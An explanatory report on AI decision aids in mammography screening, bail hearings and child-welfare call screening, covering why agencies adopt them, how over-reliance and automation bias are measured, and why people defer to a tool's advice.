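# AI decision aids in health care, bail and child welfare: why organisations adopt them and when people defer to them

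## How do people and predictive tools share a decision in these three settings?

A decision aid is software that gives a person a score, a recommendation or a draft while the person keeps the formal power to decide. Hospitals use decision aids to read scans, insurers use them to review whether to pay for a treatment, and courts and child-welfare agencies use them to sort people by risk. Many of these tools produce a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome, such as a missed court date or a child's placement in foster care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places whose courts consulted such a tool before trial.

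The tool behind a score can be anything from simple arithmetic to a large language model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in some US courts see before a bail decision, is a points table that a clerk could add up on paper. Child-welfare workers in one Colorado county have a LASSO regression, a statistical model that weights many inputs and drops the ones that add little. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of inputs at 461. Mammography systems learn from the pixels of past scans. People disagree about which tools belong in this category. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent months unable to agree on whether, for example, an Excel spreadsheet counted, according to *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021). A broad definition is more useful here because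 a judge can defer to a crude points table as easily as to a neural network.

### Three decisions

Norway's national screening programme invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read each examination independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median reading time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. Out of every 1,000 women who attended in 2024, about 72 had their cases sent to consensus, 32 came back for tests and 6 were found to have cancer.

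A radiologist's decision aid can show one score for the whole examination and mark suspicious spots on the image, each with its own score. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used this kind of display. Transpara, a commercial system that appears in *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, rounds its score to a whole number from 1 to 10. A false alarm worries a healthy woman and brings her back to the clinic for tests, which happens to roughly 26 women in every 1,000 on the Norwegian figures. A missed cancer delays the woman's diagnosis, and the disease may then surface between two screening rounds, or at the next round at a later stage, as *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains.

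A bail hearing is only slightly slower. Over 10 million people a year are booked into jail in the United States, and according to Safety and Justice Challenge's *Changing the Initial Appearance Process in Three Sites* (2025), they usually come before a court within 24 to 72 hours. One judge decides whether to release the defendant with no conditions, release them under conditions such as supervision, set a sum of money as bail, or keep them in jail until trial. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties. Before the state abolished cash bail in September 2023, the hearings ran between 4 and 6 minutes. Afterwards the overall medians barely changed, but hearings in which prosecutors asked for detention had medians of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county.

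In those minutes the judge may hear from the prosecutor about the charge and the criminal record, and from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. A judge who receives the PSA also sees scores for the defendant's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, a flag for violent crime, and in some places a recommended bail decision.

The two kinds of error in bail decisions harm different people, whereas both errors in reading a mammogram harm the patient. A false alarm means bail or detention for a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no crime. Many defendants cannot pay bail and wait in jail, and others pay hefty fees to a bail bondsman, as *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) explains. The harm can also outlast the jail stay, and *Pretrial release judgments* (2022) cites studies in which detention before trial affected the chance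 of a guilty verdict and the length of the sentence. A missed case is a released defendant who skips court or commits a crime, and the person harmed is then the victim, if there is one.

The third decision starts with a phone call reporting that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The caller is often a teacher, police officer or doctor who is legally required to report. The agency then either screens the report in and sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out and closes it without an investigation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 of these decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). In the Colorado county that *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to go through the new reports. Zytek and colleagues, also in Colorado,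 watched teams spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly reading out the details, and then decide after a minute or two of discussion.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that in Allegheny, public records on one family can run to hundreds of data fields. Nobody can read that many in the time available, so the tool reduces them to a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the child will enter foster care within two years.

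A needless investigation can cause parents and children lasting distress and hurt a parent's work prospects. A wrongly closed report can leave a child in danger and, in rare cases, ends in a death. In the national figures for 2018 that Zytek and colleagues cite, agencies received 4.3 million referrals and investigated 56% of them, and investigators found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those cases. The other 83% can't all be counted as false alarms, because an investigator who finds nothing has not shown that nothing happened. Families whose referrals are not investigated often never learn that anyone reported them.

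### Four forms of output

What a tool leaves for the user to do depends heavily on the form in which its output arrives.

Some tools only supply information. A mark on a mammogram draws the eye to a spot, and a summary of earlier reports saves a screener from searching for them. The user still has to decide what the information means, how much weight to give it and what to do.

A ranking goes further by combining the records, so the user no longer has to do this in their head. A score of 17 out of 20, for example, puts a family above most others in predicted risk. If the tool gives only a score, the user still has to decide how high the risk must be before they act. That decision is partly moral, because it depends on how many needless investigations are worth accepting to reach one more child in danger.

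When a tool makes a recommendation, someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. The judge reads "cash bail" or "release" and has to agree or disagree. Agreeing takes a second. Checking whether the recommendation is right takes about as much work as deciding the case from scratch, which is a problem if the organisation bought the tool to save time. Disagreeing may also put the judge at personal risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a user who faces an extra penalty for an error made against the recommendation, because departures trigger audits or a backlash. A judge in that position has a reason to comply whether or not the tool is accurate.

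A default recommendation takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. Allegheny's software, for instance, pre-selects "screen in" for most of the highest-scoring reports, and a supervisor has to override the selection to close one. As Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) stresses, such a flag does not oblige anyone to investigate and only makes investigation the default. But doing nothing then counts as following the tool, so a supervisor who weighed the case carefully and agreed leaves the same record as one who never looked at it.

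In practice, the boundaries between information, recommendations and defaults are blurry. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system that tags some examinations as "normal". A radiologist still reads the images, so the tag is formally information, but it seems to amount to a recommendation to move on to the next woman. The form is also more a management choice than a technical one. Zytek and colleagues class child-welfare screening as a setting where the machine provides auxiliary information and people decide. Allegheny took a score of the same general type and attached a default to part of its range, without having to change the model.

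### What counts as relying too much

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. A nurse who distrusts an alarm may still have to act on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Over-reliance can be measured as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that they reject.

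The tendencies behind those rates have older names, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It includes acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the machine didn't mark it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could be fatal for the patient.

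Counting how often people agree with the tool does not measure how much they defer to it. The table below shows why, using invented numbers. An office handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the tool's advice is right in 900 of them.

| Invented example | Staff followed the advice | Staff rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Advice was wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
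| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Staff caught 60 of the tool's 100 mistakes, so they were not simply rubber-stamping its advice, even though they agreed with it 90% of the time. They accepted 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 40 of the 900 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of about 4%. Because each case had a yes-or-no answer, rejecting wrong advice produced the right answer, and the office got 920 of the 1,000 cases right.

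Staff at another office could also agree with the same tool 90% of the time by following 810 right recommendations and 90 wrong ones. They would catch 10 mistakes but reject 90 right recommendations, so they would get 820 cases right. A flawless reviewer, who followed every right recommendation and rejected every wrong one, would also agree with this tool 90% of the time. The agreement rate mostly reflects how often the tool is right, so it doesn't distinguish the flawless reviewer from the careless office.

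Even the 40% over-reliance rate may overstate how many errors the advice caused. Some of those 40 cases might have misled a person deciding alone into the same mistake. To measure the effect of the advice, a researcher needs a comparison with people who decided without it.

Laboratory researchers often measure how much people rely on advice by asking for their answer before showing them the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the advice, calculated as the change in their answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first puts a risk at 20%, sees a machine estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight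 of 0.25. People can move towards right or wrong advice, so researchers still need to count the two separately. Both measures also require a first answer, which a judge in a five-minute hearing doesn't normally write down. The people in the experiments are mostly not judges or radiologists. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices.

People are paired with predictive tools in the hope of complementarity, which *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes as joint performance beyond what either party can reach alone. If staff in the invented office would get 850 cases right without the tool, and the tool alone gets 900 right, then the 920 they get right together counts as complementarity. The careless office, which gets 820 right with the tool, would do better to switch it off or follow it every time.

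A person can do better than the tool only by bringing something it lacks, and people in all three settings plausibly can. A judge hears from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family, which the PSA leaves out, and a child welfare screener knows what the caller said that morning. People can also care about goals outside the prediction, such as treating similar families alike. Whether they use these advantages well under time pressure has to be tested.

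### Outcomes that nobody observes

The invented table relied on knowing which advice was right. In real decisions this is often impossible, because the decision itself can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) describes three possible values for the outcome in a bail case: the defendant came back to court, the defendant did not come back, or the value is missing because the judge did not release the defendant.

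Failure-to-appear rates can mislead when they include defendants who stayed in jail, as court records in *Simple rules for complex decisions* show. Judges released 69% of defendants outright, and 15% of those people later failed to appear. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and 9% of that group failed to appear. The bail group's rate was lower only because 55% of the group stayed in jail and could not skip court. Of every 100 defendants with bail set, 45 were released and 9 of those failed to appear, a rate of 20%.

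Nobody knows what the other 55 would have done if released. They may have been riskier than the defendants who got out, if judges had set higher bail for people who worried them, or they may have been no riskier and simply had less money. Statisticians have methods for estimating the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. The missing outcomes also make over-reliance harder to measure, because if a tool recommends detention and the judge complies, no later event will show whether the recommendation was a mistake.

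*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised experiment to recover part of the missing information. Chance decides which cases come to the judge with a score attached, so the two groups of defendants are alike on average and each has about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants (these numbers are invented too), and that 600 people in the group without the score were released and behaved well, against 630 in the group with it. Since both groups have about the same number of people who would behave well, the judge must have needlessly held about 30 fewer of them when the score was available. The method gives only this difference, so it can't identify those 30 people or count all the needless detentions in either group.

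The problem is milder in the other settings. A woman whom radiologists do not call back has no biopsy, but a cancer they missed will often become apparent later. A child welfare agency can check whether a child whose report it screened out later entered foster care, but closing the report also meant that no investigator went out who might have recommended removal.

### What the tool predicts and what the organisation wants

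Even if the records were complete, the outcome they contain would seldom be the one the organisation is trying to prevent. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the public from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the county's score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The department's 2024 report defines it more exactly, as the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home in that period. Harm and removal overlap, but a child can suffer harm that no official discovers, and removal depends on what caseworkers and courts decide as well as on what happened in the home.

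Designers accept such stand-ins because they need an outcome that appears in a database. The first version of the Allegheny model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. Grimon and Mills defend foster-care placement as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files, while granting that placement involves some discretion. Their defence seems fair, though the score still doesn't measure harm.

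Choosing what a tool predicts can also set policy. Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. People with high costs may well have high needs, but a young person who costs little now would rank low, even though they could suffer more over a lifetime. If officials haven't already decided to target cost, the people who build the model make that policy decision for them.

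Even a perfectly accurate risk score may not measure how much good acting on the risk would do. Grimon and Mills distinguish between the two in investigations. The model in the county they studied predicts a level of risk, while a worker can also consider how much another visit would change. A family that scores 19 might already have a caseworker visiting every week, so another visit might add little. A visit might matter more for a family that scores 11 if a violent partner moved back in last month.

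## Why do hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies adopt these tools?

Agencies that adopt a decision aid usually say they want better decisions. Researchers who study these agencies put more weight on tight budgets, grant money and fear of scandal. An agency can have all these reasons at once, but the evidence for them differs. Officials put some reasons in writing, while researchers infer others from interviews or from what an agency stood to gain.

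### Better and more even decisions

Allegheny County's main stated reason for adopting the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is that its call screeners had more information than they could use. Before the tool started in August 2016, screeners already had to search county records on the people connected to each report and pass anything relevant to a supervisor, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The AFST weights the records the same way every time, and staff don't have to enter the data by hand, whereas a rival tool, Structured Decision Making, requires them to.

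Erin Dalton, who directs the department, made a similar argument to the Associated Press. She objected to asking workers to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to a summary of the AP report by the NCJA, a US criminal-justice association.

The county also had evidence that screeners working without a tool often made the wrong decision, which is the best argument for adopting one. Researchers scored past reports with the model and compared the scores with screeners' decisions. Screeners had closed the reports of one in four of the children the model rated at the highest risk, and nine in ten of those children were reported again within two years. Half of the highest-risk children whose reports they did investigate entered foster care within two years. Screeners had also ordered investigations in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only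 1% of those led to a placement.

For every 1,000 lowest-risk cases, the county opened 480 investigations, and about five placements followed. If it could safely skip half of those investigations, its staff would have time to investigate 240 other reports, including some of the high-risk ones that screeners had been closing.

The comparison is limited because a visit can help a family without ending in a placement, and whether anyone reports a child again depends partly on who is watching the family. The bigger problem is that the researchers compared screeners with the model but had not yet tested whether screeners decide better when they see its score. The county needed the score to improve screeners' decisions because its staff still make the decision.

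Consistency is a related motive, because two workers can read the same report and disagree, and a shared score at least gives them a common starting point. The county expected the AFST to make decisions more consistent as well as more accurate. Evaluators from Stanford University later looked at 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the launch, and found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent. With so few screeners, they could probably have detected only a very large change.

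### Saving staff time

Officials say they want these tools to speed up work. In Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026), Oklahoma's director of child welfare services, Michael Williams, hopes predictive tools will help staff "make decisions quicker". The state links the project to its wider effort to reduce paperwork and other administrative work.

Many agencies are also short of experienced staff. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on a two-year study of a Wisconsin agency where most case managers quit within their first two years. A programme director told them that only newly graduated social workers were available to hire. Such an agency has an obvious reason to want software that supplies some of what an experienced colleague would know. Saxena and Guha see this as part of a general pattern in which agencies with heavy workloads hope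 algorithms will let them do more with fewer resources.

At the screening stage, however, these tools can't save much time. Allegheny received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and a typical one took 30 to 60 minutes to process. If a score cut a hypothetical five minutes from each, the county would save about 1,300 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Larger savings would have to come from later stages, such as investigations, court cases and foster care.

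Mammography is different because reading the images is most of the work. At the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds per reading, two radiologists together spend nearly 23 hours reading 1,000 examinations. Replacing one of the two readings with software would save more than 11 hours, minus any time radiologists spent in extra consensus meetings because the software flagged more women. A large Swedish trial recorded a substantial fall in reading work.

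When an AI tool saves radiologists time, a hospital that is short of them benefits even if its payroll stays the same, because they can read other scans and patients wait less. The hospital's costs fall only if it then employs fewer people or pays for less overtime.

### Fewer jail days and foster placements

The financial argument for bail tools is that they could reduce spending on jail. In the court records used in *Simple rules for complex decisions*, about 17 of every 100 defendants stayed in jail after a judge set bail. Some of them would have returned to court and committed no crime if released. If a score helped judges identify these defendants, the county would pay for fewer jail days and have a less crowded jail, without more missed court dates.

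It is easy to overstate how much a county saves by jailing fewer people. A hypothetical jail that spends $100,000 a day to hold 1,000 people spends an average of $100 on each. Most of that money pays for the building and the guards, so releasing ten people might save only $20 a day each in food and medical care. The county saves the rest only when the jail has emptied enough to close a unit and cut shifts. Multiplying the average cost by the number of people released would therefore overstate the early savings by a factor of five.

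Risk scores also give courts an alternative to money bail. Bail sorts defendants partly by whether they can pay, and a state that abolishes it, as Illinois did in 2023, needs another way to decide whom to hold. Such reform can shift some costs as well as remove others. In the Illinois counties that Stemen and Griffin timed, detention hearings after abolition ran longer than bail hearings had before. The change in the law caused this, not risk scores, but a county that looked only at its jail budget would miss the added cost. Supervising defendants after release also requires staff.

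Federal officials make a similar argument about foster care. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the US agency that oversees child-welfare funding, announced $6 million for pilots of predictive analytics. ACF (2026) argues that the tools can reduce unnecessary entries into foster care by identifying low-risk families whom agencies can safely keep out of the system. It also hopes they will flag high-risk cases for a faster response, so that children who need a foster home get one quickly.

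These two aims have opposite effects on spending. Closing more low-risk reports saves money, but finding more children in danger adds costs because those children need visits, services and sometimes a placement. A tool could therefore work as intended and still raise an agency's costs. Organisations that pay medical bills have a simpler incentive, since they save whenever a review leads to less treatment. In one Medicare programme, contractors receive a share of the spending they prevent.

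### Blame, grants and politics

Newspapers criticise child-welfare agencies both for taking children from their parents and for failing to step in before a child dies at home. Saxena and Guha argue that this scrutiny pushes agencies towards algorithms, in the hope of making decisions that officials can defend. They also warn that busy workers can treat a tool as a safe default that shifts responsibility away from themselves.

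Protection from blame is a plausible motive for adopting these tools, but the evidence for it is mostly inference, and a score can also create new legal risks. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed staff at US public agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI*. Lawyers had advised some of them against building a new tool because its output might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. For example, if a supervisor closes a child-welfare report with a high risk score and the child is then hurt, the agency's records will show that it did not act on a warning.

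Outside money is easier to document. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each and required no matching funds. Ten jurisdictions are receiving the money, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Oklahoma got the maximum of $600,000 over three years. That is about half of the $1,185,424 that Allegheny spent building and evaluating its first model, so a grant makes a pilot much easier to start but might not pay for a comparable project. In the courts, a private foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the PSA, so counties didn't have to pay to build their own score.

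ACF presents its grant as a way of carrying out an executive order on foster care that President Trump signed on 13 November 2025. The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), directs the health secretary to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep more foster carers, match children with carers better, and send federal money where it does the most good. Screening reports of abuse is not among these purposes. The order also requires a yearly scorecard that compares states on outcomes such as unnecessary entries into foster care and the time between a report and an investigation. A state that expects to score badly has a further reason to try a tool that is supposed to improve its results.

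The agency's interest in these tools may well predate the order. On 12 May 2026, ACF (2026) listed a briefing paper on predictive risk modelling and a meeting with people from 20 states among its achievements in the 180 days since the order. But when it announced the grant sixteen days later, ACF dated a meeting on the subject to December 2024 and a briefing paper to March 2025. If these are the same meeting and paper, the order gave political backing to a project that was already under way.

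Saxena and Guha also describe subtler pressure from funders, who favour agencies that invest in "evidence-based" programmes. They argue that some agencies have rushed to adopt something to prove that they are scientific. This is a criticism of agencies in general, so it deserves less weight than their first-hand account of the Wisconsin agency.

Organisations also need the means to adopt a tool. In *The uneven deployment of algorithms as tools in government*, Whitford and Whitford studied which US crime laboratories used a system that compares images of spent cartridges to link guns to crimes. The early users were laboratories with the capacity to take it on, and later use was associated with larger budgets, the demands of the laboratory's work and its connections to other organisations. If the same pattern holds in courts and child-welfare agencies, the most overstretched offices may be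 among the last to get tools meant to relieve them.

### How agencies decide

People within an agency often disagree about these tools. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three agencies: six agency leaders, six people who built or analysed AI tools, and four who worked on or near the front line. They had written to 19 agencies, so the three that took part may be unusually willing to discuss the subject. The interviews are good evidence of how decisions about adopting these tools can go, but not of how often they go a particular way.

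A manager said that their agency built a risk score for screening reports of child maltreatment but never used it because a director opposed it. The director belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, and her own family had once been reported to child services. She doubted that the algorithm would have helped her. The manager thought she was mistaken and that it would have rated her as very low risk. The manager may have been right about the score, but it was reasonable for the director to ask how a family like hers would fare.

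Most of the leaders and developers wanted more use of AI, and they talked about having to "convince" frontline staff. One leader's pitch was that staff would be free sooner and the agency would use its resources more efficiently. Developers tended to attribute workers' doubts to poor technical knowledge or fear of losing their jobs. The workers themselves complained that managers did not understand how much work the tool would create. They also wanted a say earlier, for example in what the model should predict, but agencies mostly brought them in to test a nearly finished tool. One worker reported that even then, colleagues ran the pilot tool without really evaluating it. They may have lacked the time or not wanted to insult the developers.

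A researcher at one agency had a different objection: in their experience, agencies built tools around outcomes that mattered to the agencies themselves, such as federal targets, and paid less attention to what families wanted. The researcher had raised this so often that colleagues were tired of hearing it.

Sometimes an agency acquires an AI tool without deciding to. City officials told Kawakami and colleagues that vendors had added AI features to software the city already used, through routine updates and without telling anyone. One official was trying to list where the city was using AI. Officials could also have little control over tools they had chosen to buy. One city had bought software that rated the condition of its roads, and a council member noticed that it was steering repairs towards wealthy neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor refused to explain because the method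 was proprietary. Officials could have demanded access in the contract, but they feared that a company would then sell to a less demanding customer instead.

### A needs assessment that set foster carers' pay

At the Wisconsin agency, a plan to save money went wrong when staff and carers had reasons to change the data. The agency used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which has 104 items covering eight areas of a child's life. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care, but Saxena and Guha, who observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, report that an algorithm came to use the answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and set the payment to the foster carers.

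Policymakers expected that linking payments to each child's assessed needs would distribute money fairly and cut costs over time. They thought good care would reduce a child's needs, so the payment would fall after the next assessment. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months, using what the foster carers told them about the child's behaviour.

The flaw is that the carers supplied the information that determined their own pay. Carers would earn less at the next assessment if they had helped a child settle down, and more if they reported worse behaviour. One supervisor described carers who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child needed. Another complained that devoted carers were getting half as much as some who put in no effort.

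Caseworkers went along with raising the CANS scores because good foster homes were scarce, the basic payment was low, and a child whose carers gave up would have to move again. Experienced staff showed new colleagues how to do it without attracting attention. Some of the changes corrected a fault in the tool, which covers the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, so staff raised the scores in advance to prepare for a time when a foster parent would have to stop work. A programme director rejected the word "gaming" and regarded the changes as an ordinary part of making a policy work for people.

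The agency's data specialists described several cases in which the payment kept rising. Inflated scores also sent children to therapy they may not have needed, and the agency's underfunded system had to pay for it. Saxena and Guha do not give a total, so their study shows that costs rose in particular cases but not how much the whole programme gained or lost. The damage to the data may matter as much as the money, because once staff had adjusted the scores to produce the right payment, nobody could rely on them to show how a child was doing.

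### Whether savings appeared, and who does the extra work

Allegheny's figures are more detailed, but they do not establish a saving either. Of the $1,185,424 it spent, $500,000 went on designing the model, $280,000 on technology and about $405,000 on two outside evaluations. Allegheny County Department of Human Services claims no savings to set against this. Its figures for the share of reports that led to an investigation, and the share of those investigations after which the county offered services, allow a rough comparison:

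| Per 1,000 referrals | December 2014 to November 2015, before the AFST | December 2016 to November 2018, first version of the AFST |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 455 | 414 |
| Investigated and accepted for services | 156 | 162 |

On these numbers, investigations fell by 9% while investigators found slightly more families to help, as they should with a well-targeted tool. But the result depends on the years chosen. Elsewhere in the same document, the county reports an increase of less than one percentage point in the tool's first year. The Stanford evaluators compared about 31,000 children before the launch with 34,000 after it, adjusting for differences between them, and found no significant increase in investigations. That should reassure anyone who feared a surge in new cases, but it doesn't show that the tool reduced investigations.

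Running the tool also took work that the county had not planned for. The first design called for about 1,000 variables, many of them nearly identical, and an error in one could mean correcting each of the others separately. Changes in how health services recorded diagnoses altered some of the model's inputs, and analysts had to spot this themselves because the software did not check for it. The county had to add more quality checks after the launch and then started building a system to automate them.

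Staff shortages make such a tool attractive, but in late 2017 a shortage stopped people from using the AFST properly. Several screeners had left or were on medical leave, and calls were increasing. The remaining staff began to sort new reports into three piles (serious, possibly serious and probably not serious) before running the tool. Some reports in the last pile got high scores when someone finally ran it, in some cases a week or two later. Frontline managers had not told the department's leaders, who by the county's own account were lucky to discover the problem. The leaders then gave the screeners extra support and monitored how long reports waited.

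Adopting a tool also creates work for people who had no part in the decision. A frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that it was frustrating to hear that staff only had to "push a button", because someone must first enter the family's details carefully and consistently. At one agency, a researcher had warned about this extra work, and colleagues suggested filling in the fields automatically. The developers could not do so because they did not control the data-entry system.

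At the Wisconsin agency, another tool flagged foster children at risk of sex trafficking and referred them to a specialist team. The team received many more cases without any extra staff. According to Saxena and Guha, the children who most needed the team's expertise got too little attention. A manager who looked only at the referral stage would have thought the process quick and thorough.

The same agency had more success with a tool it designed itself, called 7ei, for "seven essential ingredients". Staff meet to score seven aspects of a child's trauma and support, and supervisors watch how the scores change instead of predicting an outcome. Caseworkers told Saxena and Guha that it helped them think through cases, though it could not overcome obstacles such as opposition from the district attorney. To make it work, the agency paid for continuing training, specialist supervision and regular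 meetings, so it was using more staff time to get better decisions.

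## Why do people defer to a tool's advice?

Hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies count on their staff to catch a tool's mistakes. The first psychologists to test whether people do this studied aviation, where companies had automated much of flying to reduce pilot error.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

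Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors.

Students who had the aid still got about five more events right overall than students who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

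The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Blind trust therefore doesn't explain their errors, and telling staff that a tool makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to prevent similar ones. However, students earning course credit had less reason to be careful than a judge or a radiologist.

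### Checking costs the user something

A person can follow wrong advice because they never looked at the other evidence, or looked and gave it too little weight. Effort helps explain why people don't look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

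The effort of checking a tool's advice depends on what the tool shows the user. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot. A score that combines hundreds of records about a family is much harder to check, because the screener would have to go back through them.

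People may also defer to a tool because they have little incentive to check its advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that earlier participants often had no incentive to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill.

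A simple rule combines these influences. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and a check catches a share *d* of its mistakes. Each uncaught mistake costs the user *L*, and each check costs the user *c*. Someone who never checks loses *p* × *L* per case on average. Someone who always checks pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because some mistakes get past the check. Checking is the cheaper option when

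*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In words, a user checks when the cost of checking is less than the error rate times the chance of catching the error times the loss the user bears. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) gives a more general version, in which a rational agent verifies advice only if doing so reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The version here assumes that checking never leads the user to reject good advice, which is optimistic.

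Few people do this calculation at work, but it helps predict where they will fail to check a tool's advice. The important term is *L*, which covers only the user's own loss, including blame, extra work and the distress of having harmed someone. Even with that distress counted, a child left in danger loses far more than the screener who closed the report, so an amount of checking that is reasonable for the screener can be too little for the family.

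### Why a more accurate tool gets less checking

If the tool's error rate, *p*, falls and nothing else changes, checking its advice becomes less worthwhile. In an invented example, a check takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and the user would give up 400 minutes of their own time to avoid one uncaught mistake. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, each check is worth an expected 16 minutes to the user (0.05 × 0.8 × 400), so they check. If the office then buys a tool that is wrong in only 2% of cases, each check is worth 6.4 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so the user stops checking.

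In 1,000 cases, the old tool made 50 mistakes and the user caught 40, leaving 10. The new tool makes 20 and the user catches none. Twice as many errors now get through because the tool improved, although the office has saved 200 hours of checking.

A manager could try to get users to check the tool's advice again by increasing the loss they bear from an error. At a 5% error rate, that loss has to be equivalent to at least 300 minutes of the user's time before checking is worthwhile. The threshold rises to 750 minutes at 2% and 1,500 at 1%. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who reach a similar conclusion about companies. They find that as an AI system becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it can become harder and more expensive. Rewarding good results does not help much, because someone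 who never checks a reliable tool's output gets nearly the same results as someone who checks it carefully.

Under the rule, people choose whether to check, but their attention can also slip without their deciding to stop checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Skitka's students, who also had a joystick task, were in this position. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that having too little to do is also a problem, because people's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls. Together, these ideas suggest that giving staff fewer tasks won't necessarily make them more vigilant.

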